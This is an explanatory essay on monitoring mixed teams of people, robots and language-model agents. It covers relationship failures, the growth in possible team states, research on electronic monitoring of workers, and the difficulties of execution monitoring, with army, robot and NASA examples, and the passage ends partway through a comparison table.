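# Monitoring mixed teams of people and machines: why it is hard and what helps

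## What is a mixed team, and what does it mean to monitor one?

A mixed team is a group of people and machines that cooperate on a shared task. Its members may be soldiers, office workers, robots, software agents, or anyone or anything else that carries out part of the task. The overseer is the person who is responsible for what the team does and can step in. Monitoring the team means finding out, while the work is under way, what the members are doing and whether the task is still on course. One person cannot follow a large or fast team for long, so the overseer relies on a monitor, a program that tracks the team for the overseer or for the members.

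Research on the problem took much of its present shape between 2000 and 2003. Kaminka and Tambe (2000), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, used teams of simulated helicopter pilots to study how closely members must watch one another for the team to catch its own failures. Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2003), in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, focused on a human commander and asked what a program should alert that person to, and when. In 2026, many of the machine members are language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions with software tools.

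A monitor needs something to compare events with, usually the shared plan that the team uses to coordinate, which describes who should do what, when and in what order. In Wilkins and colleagues' version, each member has a partially ordered set of tasks, so the plan fixes the sequence of some tasks and lets others run in either order or at the same time. The plan also holds coordinating instructions, commitments between members and some of the effects that its steps should have. These expected effects let the monitor detect deviations. If the plan puts a unit at a crossroads by seven o'clock and the unit's position reports put it a kilometre away, either the unit is in trouble or the plan is out of date.

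Few teams already have such a plan. The US Army's standard written order had a required structure, but most of its entries were free text that no program could interpret, so Wilkins and colleagues had to build their own models of the army's missions before they could monitor anything.

### Monitoring, planning, control and evaluation

Planning means deciding what should happen, while monitoring means finding out what is happening. What monitoring reveals can be a reason to change the plan. In the army system of Wilkins and colleagues, the program raises the alert and the commander revises the plan.

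In engineering, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), "control" usually means the whole process of managing a system's behaviour towards a desired outcome, often in a feedback loop, and monitoring is one part of that process. For teams, a narrower sense is more useful, in which control means changing what the members do, for instance by halting one of them or giving it a different task. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It defines human oversight as requiring people both to monitor an AI system and to intervene when a risk calls for it. Intervening requires the understanding to see that action is needed and the causal influence to carry it out. For example, a commander who learns that a platoon is lost but has no working radio has monitored the platoon well but lacks the influence to control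 it.

Evaluation before deployment is another separate activity. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, a 2026 report by Rao, Keller and colleagues from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that it happens mostly in controlled test environments. A test can show that a robot navigates well or that an agent writes working code, but not where the robot is now or whether two agents editing the same file have any record of each other's work.

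### Three teams

The largest of the example teams is an army battalion of 400 to 600 soldiers and vehicles, divided into companies of about 100 and platoons of about 30. Wilkins and colleagues built an execution assistant for it, a monitor that compares incoming events with the shared plan and alerts the overseer. Soldiers and vehicle crews carry out the plan, with robots to join them eventually. They all carry satellite positioning, a computer and a communication link, and a network distributes their locations along with sensor sightings of hostile forces. Commanders at battalion, company and platoon level each have a copy of the assistant that tracks the units directly below them. The commander decides how to respond and is responsible for the result. Wilkins and colleagues tested the assistant only in a detailed military simulator.

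Their other team is a handful of ground and air robots with one human controller. The robots search an area and pursue intruders. They must negotiate among themselves over who does what, because contact with the controller may be limited during a mission. Each robot runs its own execution assistant, which sends alerts to the robot's control software and to the controller. The software may change the robot's behaviour at once. The controller does not want to steer the robots but must be able to intervene. The machines make most of the decisions, but a person is still responsible for them. In the physical trials, two robots pursued two others; the air robots were only simulated.

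The third team works in an office in 2026. Several people and several language-model agents share one workspace, typically a chat channel and the documents and code the team uses. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes such teams inside the company. Anthropic makes the Claude models and sells the product these teams use, so the account is favourable. In one example, agents maintain a codebase by sorting feedback, planning, writing code, reviewing changes and reporting status. Each agent has its own task and schedule, while people set the goals and review the output.

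Both people and agents monitor the work in such an office. Anyone in a channel can see what its agent is working on, and administrators can read a log of everything the agent has done and who requested it, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026). Often one agent's job is to check another's work.

Responsibility is harder to assign. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains that the agent in a shared channel acts through its own accounts, which an administrator sets up, because several people steer it at once and no single person's permissions would always fit. For Microsoft's agent management system, *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* requires every agent identity to have a human sponsor from its creation. The sponsor is accountable for the agent's lifecycle and access decisions, while separate owners manage its credentials and configuration. This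 makes someone responsible for each agent, but an organisation that also wants someone to answer for what the people and agents produce together, as the battalion commander does, has to appoint that person.

### What makes a group a team

Two theories from the 1990s describe what people and machines need, beyond working in the same place, to be a team. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) begins with the difference between ordinary traffic and a convoy. Drivers in traffic act at the same time, and road signs coordinate them, but they are not working as a team. Suppose that driver A agrees to lead driver B until B knows the way home, and each knows that the other will do their part for as long as they do their own. This agreement is still too weak to make them a team. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has reason to give up, and nothing in the agreement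 stops him from speeding away. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may assume that B has recognised the road, and drive on.

The theory of Joint Intentions closes the gap with a joint commitment. Two members have one when they mutually believe that the goal is not yet achieved and that both want it achieved. Mutual belief means that each believes it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on. The commitment must also last until the two mutually believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer worth having for the reason they adopted it. Until then, each must either keep pursuing the goal or, having privately discovered that it is achieved or impossible, be committed to telling the other.

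*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) shows what happens without that duty to report. In one run with simulated helicopter pilots, the company commander broke off an engagement and flew home, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. A joint commitment would have obliged the commander to tell them. It would have helped less in another case, in which a scout crashed into a hillside and the company waited indefinitely for its message. Levesque and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that members can always eventually reach the correct mutual belief, but a crashed scout cannot report anything. Somebody has to notice that the scout has gone silent, which is one reason even a team of fully committed members needs monitoring.

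The other theory, SharedPlans, gives a more detailed account of the plan and of how teammates help each other. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) uses the example of Kate and Dan, who agree to cook dinner. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make the dessert together. Under this theory, they have a collaborative plan when they mutually believe in a recipe for the dinner, even if it is still incomplete; each intends that the dinner get made and that the other succeed with their part; and there are individual or joint plans for the pieces. Kate doesn't need to know how Dan layers his lasagna, but she does need to know if he wants the only pan when she does, and her intention that he succeed gives her a reason to work around him.

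Both theories serve as specifications for designing agents, and Grosz and Kraus say that they do not claim to describe completely how people collaborate. *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (2023) challenges part of these theories, arguing that joint behaviour does not require full common belief, the endless series of "each believes that the other believes". A weaker form, tied to the members' actions, is enough, and teams can achieve it when the full form is out of reach.

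For monitoring, the weaker reading is probably the safer one to work with, since even modest agreement turns out to be hard to keep up. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, observed a small scientific team whose people and agents drew on one repository of notes, specifications and earlier work. When an agent put a single question to the group, three people gave three different answers. They had the same files and did not have the same plan in mind. The study is qualitative and followed only four participants, so it cannot show how common such gaps are, though it does show that access to a shared plan and mutual belief about it can come apart. (When Lindley and colleagues write that an agent "understands" something, they mean only the representations it maintains and the actions it produces. "Belief" in a machine member is best read in the same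 way.)

### Why the overseer needs automated help

People have long supervised teams without help from programs. Wilkins and colleagues give four reasons why this is no longer enough for the teams they have in mind. The most obvious is the volume of data, because cheap sensors and fast networks deliver more than a person can read. In a simulated 90 minutes of fighting, the network passed more than 45,000 events to the execution assistant, or about eight every second.

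A plan that coordinates several hundred members is also too complex for one person to check against events while it runs, because the same delay may be harmless to one unit and ruinous to another that was counting on the delayed step. Some situations call for a response within a few seconds, and the army users required an alert within five seconds of a new fact arriving. Finally, machines fail in different ways that need different remedies. A robot that has stopped moving may be stuck, or it may be waiting for a satellite fix, and a person who has to tell these cases apart for several robots while under fire will want help. All four pressures grow as the pace of decisions rises or the overseer comes under stress.

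As a remedy, Wilkins and colleagues propose that the program examine every incoming report while the overseer attends to more important work and looks at the display when an alert arrives. This makes the choice of alerts critical, and false alarms are among the difficulties that recur wherever people have tried this. Wilkins and colleagues had experts judge the alerts and measured how fast the alerts came, but they did not compare commanders with and without the assistant. Their claim that it improves decisions therefore rests on argument and expert opinion.

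The four reasons seem to carry over unevenly to the office of 2026. A reply within seconds matters less when a task runs for hours, but volume matters at least as much. Members of a machine-learning research team told Lindley and colleagues that agents had increased the team's output and widened the gap between what the team produced and what any one person understood. Anthropic reports that some of its staff now use agents that only decide which messages deserve a person's attention, which is close to the job Wilkins and colleagues gave their execution assistant.

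The design rests on a stated assumption that humans are "ultimately responsible for team behavior". The reasons were partly practical. Mistakes could kill people, and the army users were unwilling to hand decisions to a machine. The commander also knew things that nobody had modelled, such as how an operation would look in the international press. The assumption also reduces what the monitor needs. Because a person makes the final judgement and can allow for missing reports, the monitor can work with less information about the members and less reliable communication than a fully automatic system would need. This leaves part of the work to the overseer, who can allow for missing information only if they know it is missing. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so.

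## How does overseeing a team differ from overseeing a single system?

Overseeing a mixed team takes more than giving each member its own monitor and assuming all is well until a monitor raises an alarm, partly because the members depend on one another and partly because some of them are people. Separate monitors may be enough for machines that work independently.

### Failures between members

Kaminka and Tambe began studying how to monitor teams because the simulated helicopter pilots and soccer players they helped build and maintain kept failing in ways nobody had foreseen. In one run, three pilots were to fly to a waypoint, a set position on the map. Two, the attackers, were to land there and wait while the third, the scout, flew ahead to look for the enemy. One attacker landed as planned, but the other's sensor failed, so it didn't detect the waypoint and flew on towards the enemy with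 the scout.

In another run, all three pilots reached the waypoint, and the scout found the enemy and radioed the attackers to join it. One attacker did not receive the message and stayed behind indefinitely while its teammates went on with the mission.

Checking the stranded attacker alone would have revealed very little. It had landed in the right place and was waiting for a signal, as the plan required until one arrived. The attacker that missed the waypoint had a faulty sensor, but it too was following the plan correctly given what it had sensed. As a safeguard, each pilot watched for events that should make it change plan, such as the scout's message, but these checks depended on the same sensors and radios that had failed. Since no teammate reported a problem, each pilot kept acting as if the others were at the same stage of the plan.

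Kaminka and Tambe classify such cases as relationship failures, meaning breakdowns between members rather than faults within one of them. They define a relationship as a relation between the states of several members, and the basic one in a team is that everyone is carrying out the same team plan. In a convoy, checking the relationships means checking whether the cars share a heading and a destination. Whether that heading leads to the destination is a separate question that also arises for a single car.

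The two researchers collected dozens of reports like these from the helicopter and soccer simulations. By their preliminary count, more than 30% of the reported failures were relationship failures. The agents involved did not detect their own error in any of the cases, but human observers typically noticed it quickly. Someone who sees one attacker land while the other flies on can tell that something is wrong without knowing which plan either is following.

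The 30% figure is a poor guide to how common such failures are elsewhere, because the members were all software agents in simulators and people may have reported obvious failures more readily than subtle ones. Rates could be quite different in a battalion, in an office, or among language-model agents, which have coordination failures of their own. The cases do show that a team can break down while each member's behaviour looks right from that member's point of view.

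Agreement does not guarantee success either. Kaminka and Tambe worked through every combination of failures that could arise in the two missions. In nine of the 11 combinations in which something goes wrong, the pilots disagree. In the other two, they agree but still fail. All three may miss the waypoint and fly on together, or the scout may never find the enemy, so that it keeps searching and the attackers keep waiting. (The counts do not show how often each case would occur.) A program that detects disagreement would miss both cases, so the overseer still needs to check progress towards the goal.

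### The number of team states

Human observers spotted the separated helicopters at a glance. A program has a harder time because it must distinguish a very large number of possible situations. If each of *N* members may be following any one of *M* plans, the team has *M*^*N* possible combinations. With 10 plans and five members, there are 100,000 combinations, and all five members follow the same plan in only 10 of them. Adding a sixth member raises the total to a million, but there are still only 10 combinations in which everyone follows the same plan.

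Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing*, prove the general version of this result and build a monitor around it. They use "coherence" for the assumption that members who should be executing a plan together are doing so. Members can be coherent while doing different things. In the simulated evacuation of civilians they monitored, some helicopters transported people while others escorted them, all under one agreed plan for the landing zone. Given the shared plan and each member's role, the monitor can work out what each member should be doing.

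*M*^*N* is an upper limit, since roles and the order of tasks rule out many combinations in practice. A monitor that can see every member clearly does not have to list them all. Five reliable readings, one per member, are enough to determine the state of a five-member team. Monitoring becomes harder when the readings are ambiguous, because each ambiguous reading multiplies the number of possible team states.

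The helicopter pilots provide a small example, this time with nothing wrong. The scout is flying ahead. It could be following the plan to fly the route or the plan to wait at the waypoint, because the waiting plan also sends the scout forward while the attackers wait. Both attackers have landed, and each could be following the waiting plan or an order from headquarters to halt. With two possibilities for each of the three pilots, there are eight combinations for the team, and all three pilots agree in only one. The other seven would be relationship failures, and an observer could not rule them out from the pilots' visible behaviour alone.

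Monitoring a team as if its members were independent can be very inaccurate. Kaminka and colleagues studied a monitor for an evacuation team of 11 to 20 software agents running on machines across the United States. The monitor could see only the messages the agents sent one another, on average one for every 20 changes in the agents' states. When it tracked each agent independently, its average accuracy was below 4%. Accuracy rose to 84% on average when it used knowledge of who worked with whom and when they normally communicated, because a message from one agent was then also evidence about its teammates. Human novices given the same job were about 60% accurate.

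The drawback of this improvement is that the monitor doesn't consider states in which members follow different plans. In the example with five members, assuming coherence leaves 10 states to consider and excludes 99,990, and the attacker stranded at the waypoint would be in one of the excluded states. Kaminka and colleagues acknowledge that their fastest method loses accuracy in certain coordination failures, although a monitor that reasons only about agreement can still detect some disagreements. An overseer who relies on such a monitor needs to know that the coherence assumption, which makes a large team manageable, is least reliable when the team's coordination is failing.

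### Seeing inside people and machines

Some team members are much easier to monitor than others. In Kaminka and Tambe's formal account, a pilot that monitors its team has exactly one candidate for its own current plan, because it has direct access to its own state. For each teammate, it has a set of possible plans that fit what it can see. Designers can extend the same direct access to other machines by making them report their state. A robot can transmit its current task, its battery level and whether it has a satellite fix.

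Nobody can build such a report into a person. In the army battalion, people carry out most of the actions, so Wilkins and colleagues had to rely on positioning devices and on what people chose to report. A position fix may show that a platoon has stopped at a crossroads, but not whether it is lost, resting or waiting for another unit. The monitor has to infer the reason, or somebody has to ask, which takes up both people's time.

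Human reports also vary in quality, so Wilkins and colleagues suggest that a monitor might weigh them according to who is reporting and in what situation. Ideally, the execution assistant would also allow for the overseeing commander's workload and existing knowledge, but it can only estimate both.

The imbalance may be even greater in an office, where a log can record every message and edit an agent makes but not a decision two colleagues reach over lunch. This makes relationship failures between a person and a machine particularly hard to detect. A monitor can compare two agents' plans using their records, but to compare an agent's plan with a person's, it has to infer what the person plans to do.

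However, machines cannot always be inspected, because instrumenting one requires both the right and the means to change it. The evacuation team combined software from four research groups, already running at several government laboratories and universities. Changing each program to report its status would have been difficult and could have upset the carefully designed timing of the tasks. In trial runs, checking on the team sometimes took what Kaminka and colleagues call "a series of frantic phone calls" between operators in different states.

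People's internal states can be partly monitored. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* (2026) reports that an Australian mining company used headbands that track brainwaves and reduced fatigue-related accidents to almost zero. But a fatigue sensor doesn't reveal what a person plans to do. It can indicate that a driver is about to fall asleep without showing that the driver is heading for the wrong site.

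### What monitoring does to people

Fitting a person with a sensor may also change how they work. Psychologists have studied this for decades as electronic performance monitoring, the use of technology to observe, record and analyse how employees do their jobs. On average, it has almost no effect on performance and a small, fairly consistent effect on stress.

In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2023) combined studies of more than 23,000 people, including call-centre workers, office staff and police on patrol. Scientific American reports that they found no correlation between monitoring and performance, and that monitoring of any type tended to increase stress. A 2020 version of the analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, covers 17,512 people and gives detailed effect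 sizes. In *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) separately analysed 70 samples. The table gives the correlations from both, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 version | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
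| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Counterproductive behaviour | – | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

Both performance intervals include zero, and both stress intervals lie above it. The stress effect is modest, since even the larger correlation, 0.19, corresponds to less than 4% of the variation in stress between people. The two groups probably drew on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

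An average over all studies may understate the strain of working under a monitor every day. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation between monitoring and stress of 0.16 in real workplaces and 0.00 in laboratories. The difference may arise because laboratory tasks can be short and artificial. In one study, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Simulator trials therefore call for caution, since they may show that a monitor works without showing how months of monitoring would affect the people on the team.

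*Electronic Monitoring at Work* (König, 2024) suggests that the near-zero result for performance could conceal opposing effects. In a study described by Scientific American, electronically monitored truck drivers were less likely to exceed their daily driving hours but more likely to crash. Some employees also find ways around the measurement, such as tapping a key now and then while they read a book. Fortune (2022) describes research in which monitored workers shifted responsibility for their actions to the authority watching them. That would be bad for a team, because an overseer cannot catch every mistake and depends on members to report their own.

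*Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance* (Zhang, Sun and Jin, 2025) reports contrary evidence, based on data collected from 223 employees in China at two points in time. Monitoring was associated with better performance, whether it was meant to develop employees or to prevent misconduct, partly through employees' greater confidence in their abilities. A study of this type cannot easily separate the effect of monitoring from the effects of other things that well-run firms do.

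Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, ran a randomised trial with workers hired in an online labour market. They randomly assigned both whether software monitored the workers and whether the workers received an explanation that referred to their earlier productivity. Monitoring had no significant effect on performance on average, but output fell when the researchers introduced or removed monitoring without giving a reason. So how an organisation presents a log to its staff may affect their work more than whether it keeps one.

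People's reactions also depend on who is watching. In an experiment with 886 people, Wolff, Niessen and colleagues found that employees felt their privacy was more invaded and were more anxious about being evaluated when managers could see the data, according to *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025), a notice from their German university, FAU. Replacing the manager with a program does not seem to help. Researchers at Cornell University found that people under algorithmic surveillance felt less autonomy, complained more and performed worse, according to SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals. *The algorithmic management paradox*, a 2026 review, concludes that such reactions are milder when the feedback is meant to help people improve and does not trigger automatic discipline.

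All this suggests that using one logging policy for every member of a mixed team would be a mistake. Recording each step a person takes is likely to add stress and unlikely to improve their work. Logging a robot this closely uses bandwidth, storage and engineering time, but doesn't cause the robot stress. Language-model agents are a less certain case, because the text they receive may indicate that someone is watching.

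Detecting a relationship failure takes much less than that. The people who spotted the separated helicopters needed to see only that two attackers were no longer doing compatible things. To check whether a person is still following the shared plan, a monitor could ask for a short update at the points where other members depend on that person, without tracking keystrokes or screen time. This fits the finding of Ravid and colleagues in 2020 that organisations which monitor more openly and less invasively can expect better attitudes from their workers.

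It is hard to keep logs of machines separate from logs of people, because a detailed record of a machine often includes the people who work with it. An administrator who opens the log of Anthropic's workplace agent to trace an error can also see how often a colleague asked for help and with what. Someone needs that access so that the organisation can investigate failures, but the experiments suggest that access should be limited and that the people in the log should know who can read it and why.

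None of these studies looked at mixed teams. Half of the studies Siegel and colleagues analysed date from 2009 or earlier, and much of the field research took place in call centres, where the work is highly standardised. The effects could be better or worse for a soldier whose position report may bring help, or for an engineer who shares a channel with six agents.

### Do these differences disappear when there is only one system?

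Overseeing a team differs from overseeing a single machine in how unwanted combinations of states are prevented. The designer of a machine can often build it so that two components cannot enter conflicting modes. Team members, however, choose their own next steps, and they stay in agreement only as long as messages and observations sustain it. The number of possible combinations grows the same way in both cases. A single machine with five components, each of which can be in any of 10 modes, also has 100,000 configurations.

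Relationship failures also occur in single systems, though to a lesser degree. Two components of one machine can act on conflicting values of the same quantity, and Kaminka and Tambe's definition of a relationship would cover them if each counted as an agent. The risk grows as the parts become more independent. A water pump has few ways to fail like this, but a large online service is fairly close to a team because separate groups run and update its programs.

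People who oversee a single system also commonly have a limited view of what happens inside it. Wilkins and colleagues say intensive care has monitoring problems much like their own. A patient is a single system, and doctors know its state largely through outward signs and measurements. With a team, the view is also uneven, because the overseer can have a full record of one member and only a dot on a map for another.

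Research on reactions to monitoring concerns individual employees, so it applies equally to people working alone and people in teams, but hardly to ordinary machines. In a team, however, the effects can spread, because a member who avoids the log also becomes harder for teammates to follow.

On this view, much of what makes a team hard to oversee also makes a single system hard to oversee, but to a lesser degree. Wilkins and colleagues' list of universal monitoring problems supports this. It has seven entries, including false alarms and reasoning about time, and only one, synchronisation between agents, clearly requires more than one agent.

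## Which difficulties recur in every domain?

Wilkins and colleagues list seven difficulties that they expect in any execution monitoring and four more that arise when the monitor serves a person in a fast-moving setting. They took the seven largely from earlier work and gave most of them only a sentence or two. Both of the systems they built were military, so looking at a civilian team makes it easier to see whether the same difficulties occur elsewhere.

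*Distributed Operations among Human-Agent Teams for Testing Crew Water Recovery Systems* (Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues, 2004) describes a team of engineers and software at NASA's Johnson Space Center that in 2004 was testing equipment to purify waste water for astronauts. Software ran the equipment, and a person had to step in only when the software could not handle a problem. One engineer was on duty, another was the backup, and a coordinator knew the equipment best. All of them had other work and were often in other buildings, so each had a software assistant that watched for events and passed on those relevant to that person's role. A central planner assigned the repair tasks.

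### Seven difficulties in any execution monitoring

A monitor's *sensitivity* is its ability to detect problems, which it must maintain while doing other tasks. Before the water laboratory had its assistants, the engineer on duty watched data displays in the office and tried to check them every four hours when elsewhere. A fault could go unnoticed for most of that time, and overnight it could last until somebody happened to see it.

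A monitor must also *reason about time*, because a plan describes things that have not happened yet, and an event may be early, late or no longer possible. In one NASA drill, the planner allowed too little time for a repair because engineers needed longer to reach the laboratory from offices off the site. Travel took up to half the duration of some tasks. A monitor that relies on such an estimate will treat an engineer who is on the way as one who has failed to respond.

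*Concurrent processes* cause trouble when two activities are each correct but interfere with each other. *Human-Agent Teams for Extended Control Operations in Space* gives an example from life-support tests at the same centre, where software moved oxygen from a chamber of growing wheat to the crew's chamber. Calibrating the oxygen sensor makes it send high readings. If the software acts on these readings, it draws off oxygen and the level in the chamber falls too low. To avoid this, someone must take the sensor offline before calibrating it, so the software has to allow for what the person is doing.

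*Synchronisation between agents* means getting the right information to the right members at the right time. The water laboratory failed at this on 28 January 2004, when the control software lost communication at 5:30 a.m. and stopped. The assistant paged the engineer on duty, but the pager's battery was dead and the backup had no pager. Colleagues who arrived first noticed the problem but decided not to phone the engineer because they assumed the page had gone through. The engineer found out on arriving at nine. Afterwards the team bought pagers for everyone and reminded people to phone anyway.

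*False and redundant alarms* are a familiar problem in hospitals. Tsien and Fackler (1997) found that 86% of the alarms in a paediatric intensive care unit were false, a rate that Wilkins and colleagues think would probably make a monitor useless in fast-paced operations. In the water laboratory's first months, two of the three alarms for lost communication were false, though three alarms are too few to give a meaningful rate. The coordinator could set one off by accident while working on the control system. The engineer on duty therefore learned to check a display of everyone's location first and, if the coordinator was in the laboratory, to phone and ask. Knowing where the coordinator was helped the engineer sort out false alarms more than a better sensor would have.

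Monitors must *combine event-driven with goal-driven behaviour*, reacting to what happens without losing their place in the plan. For part of the wheat test, the software had to send oxygen to a waste incinerator every fourth day, after storing it for about a day. If carbon dioxide had risen unexpectedly while the software was storing oxygen, it would have had to respond quickly and still have enough oxygen ready for the incinerator.

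*Reasoning about adversaries* fits the universal list less well, and Wilkins and colleagues themselves say only that "many" real domains have adversaries. Opponents are a special problem because, unlike a patient's pulse, they may try to be hard to predict, as in the simulated soccer matches that Kaminka and Tambe monitored. Wilkins and colleagues also count forces of nature that make events uncertain as adversaries, but this makes the entry too broad to mean much, since a clogged filter calls for a model of wear rather than an inference about anyone's intentions. A hospital or a spacecraft needs adversarial reasoning only if someone may be attacking its computers.

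### Four difficulties when the monitor serves a person

The second group of difficulties arises because the monitor reports to a person with limited time. *Adaptivity* is the need to fit the monitor's output to that person's requirements and preferences, and its analysis to the pace of events. At the water laboratory, the roles of duty engineer and backup changed hands every week, so the assistants had to change which notices they sent to whom. A fault was also less urgent when no test was running.

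*Plan- and situation-specific monitoring* is necessary because the same event can ruin one plan without affecting another. On the day before each incineration, the wheat chamber's software was supposed to store oxygen instead of sending it to the crew. A monitor with a fixed rule that oxygen must always flow to the crew would have raised an alarm every fourth day. One that used the schedule could have treated the same reading as normal on that day and as a fault on the others. Wilkins and colleagues often had to tailor the monitoring to individual tasks. They add that the program and the person must both be able to understand the plan to discuss deviations from it.

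The difficulty they call *reactivity* is staying responsive when data arrive quickly and decisions cannot wait. No system has the computing power to run every useful analysis on every report, so designers have to choose which to run. The water laboratory had few computers, and Schreckenghost and colleagues combined most of their programs into a single process on each machine, limited the number of stored notices, and recorded measurements less often when nothing was happening. They found that a failure in one data server could stop every program that shared its process, and had to change the software to keep the others running.

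Finally, the monitor has to give *high-value alerts suited to the user*. Reporting every possible problem is easy, but people soon ignore a program that does so. The designer must leave out alerts that are not worth the interruption, including repeated ones about a slowly worsening condition. If a patient's temperature climbs past four limits in an hour, all four alarms are true, but the last may add little to what the nurse already knows. Alerts must also be clear to the person who receives them. In a surprise drill at the water laboratory, engineers away from their screens received pager messages that meant little without the information on the display. The team found it helped to name the task clearly and explain why someone had to do it.

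The two groups overlap considerably. Adaptivity is largely sensitivity that the user can adjust, and false alarms appear in both groups, as errors in the first and as a drain on someone's attention in the second. The four are probably better understood as forms the general problems take once a busy person depends on the monitor than as additional problems.

### How the domain changes the solution

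Wilkins and colleagues argue that the difficulties are the same across domains, but that the properties of each domain determine how to deal with them. They compare their battalion with the evacuation team of Kaminka and colleagues. Both teams had scattered members and a shared plan in changing conditions, but the two research groups chose opposite ways of finding out what the members were doing.

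The army and evacuation teams differed mainly in whether their members could be modified. Army engineers could attach a positioning device to a soldier or a vehicle, whereas the evacuation team's programs were hard to change. The second difference was bandwidth. Announcing every change of plan would have multiplied the evacuation team's messages. The army's network had more capacity, and it used less of it by combining sensor readings near their source and sending information only to units whose task, location or place in the hierarchy made it relevant.

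The reliability of communication affects how a monitor should treat silence. In the robot team, a robot that sent no status report for five seconds triggered an alert. These alerts were useful because they usually indicated a hardware, software or network fault that people would otherwise have taken much longer to notice. At the water laboratory, the least reliable communication was with the people. The team there sent critical notices by email as well as pager, let engineers confirm a task by replying to a page, and kept the telephone as another means of contact.

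How quickly a situation changes determines how much of the response can wait for a person. A robot chasing an intruder had to recalculate its route at least once a second, so its own software had to act. The NASA planner could page the duty engineer, wait for an answer, and give the job to the backup if none came. In the worst drill, with one engineer in an important meeting and the other off site, the team still solved the problem in about an hour.

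Monitoring an intelligent adversary calls for separate methods from monitoring one's own team. The battalion had precise, trustworthy data about its own units, but its information about the enemy came from combined sensor readings and was highly uncertain. Wilkins and colleagues used different algorithms for friendly and enemy units and gave threats to life the highest priority.

The division of work between person and machine may depend most on how well designers can model the tasks. NASA's Remote Agent, which monitored the Deep Space One spacecraft, dealt only with mechanical devices whose behaviour engineers had described formally, so it could work without a human in the loop. This placed a heavier burden on its planning software. People are harder to model. Wilkins and colleagues listed 62 kinds of army mission and implemented 37, covering only time and location for those. Their assistant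 could report that a unit was late, but not that it had lost too many soldiers to succeed. The water laboratory's software had a similar gap when someone turned a valve by hand, and had to infer the action from the valve's data or the person's location, or ask.

These cases mostly support the claim that the domain changes the solution but not the problem. There are two exceptions. Most of the adversarial problem disappears when there is no opponent, and nobody has to decide which alerts deserve a person's attention during the normal operation of a fully automatic spacecraft.

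### How strong is the evidence for generality?

The best evidence Wilkins and colleagues offer is how quickly they moved their system from infantry to robots. The army version had taken several person-months, and they built the first robot version in about one person-week. In that time they connected new data sources, chose and wrote the monitoring algorithms, linked them to the robots' plans, and wrote rules for deciding which alerts were worth giving. They kept the basic architecture and the way of representing plans.

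This is impressive software engineering but weaker evidence about monitoring in general. Most of the effort on the army version had gone into learning from experts and modelling what they knew. The robots' plans and missions already existed, and the first robot version detected only five conditions, such as a robot being stuck or having reached its waypoint. So the week reflects how little work it took to reuse the program once others had done much of the modelling. A hospital adopting the system would have to start by learning from experts and modelling what they know.

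The two domains were also similar in that both were military, had an enemy nearby, and had explicit plans that a program could read. The same team at one research institute built both systems and knew what the code could and could not do. The claim may still be right, but a second success by the same people in a related field should raise confidence in it only a little.

A later project, described in *Airlift Mission Monitoring and Dynamic Rescheduling* (Wilkins, Smith and colleagues, 2008), used the framework in a prototype for US Air Force flight managers, who follow weather, airport operations and the state of aircraft. The managers were overburdened with data, and a decision that helped one flight often harmed another. This project was somewhat different from the earlier ones because much of the managers' work resembles running a civilian airline, but the customer was still military,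 and Wilkins and Lee had worked on the earlier systems.

Evidence from other groups seems more persuasive to me than a further transfer by the original authors would be.

The NASA engineers worked separately, on a civilian system, but also ran into late notices, false alarms and badly timed plans. In *An Environment for Distributed Collaboration Among Humans and Software Agents*, Martin, Schreckenghost and colleagues name difficulties that include too little notification of important events and too little ability to adjust how independently an agent acts. Both are close to entries in the list of Wilkins and colleagues. Martin and colleagues also name mismatches between a person's mental model of an agent and how the agent actually works, which that list does not cover.

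*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) lists challenges for people working with language-model agents, including variation in the role, timing and style of human feedback, the difficulty of building agents that truly adapt, and the need for continued monitoring after deployment. This list, too, is based on argument rather than a test, but it suggests that adaptivity is still a problem even though the technology has changed since 2003.

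The water laboratory, the battalion and the robots all had plans that software could read. Few teams have such a plan, and monitoring without one remains largely untested.

### The "Ten Challenges"

A year after Wilkins and colleagues published their lists, Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) published another in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. They began with what people need in order to work together. People must agree to cooperate, be able to predict and redirect one another, and maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share. The researchers call the agreement the Basic Compact. It is often unspoken and needs constant renewal. As with a joint commitment, anyone who intends to drop out has to signal it, much as a driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on the emergency blinkers to warn others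 that the car will not behave as usual.

The ten challenges apply these requirements to machines. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) had earlier stated the core of the idea more briefly in *How to make automated systems team players*. They asked for observability, so that users can see what the machine is doing and will do next, and directability, so that users can change it. The table compares the ten challenges with the list by Wilkins and colleagues.

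| Concern | Wilkins and colleagues | Klein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
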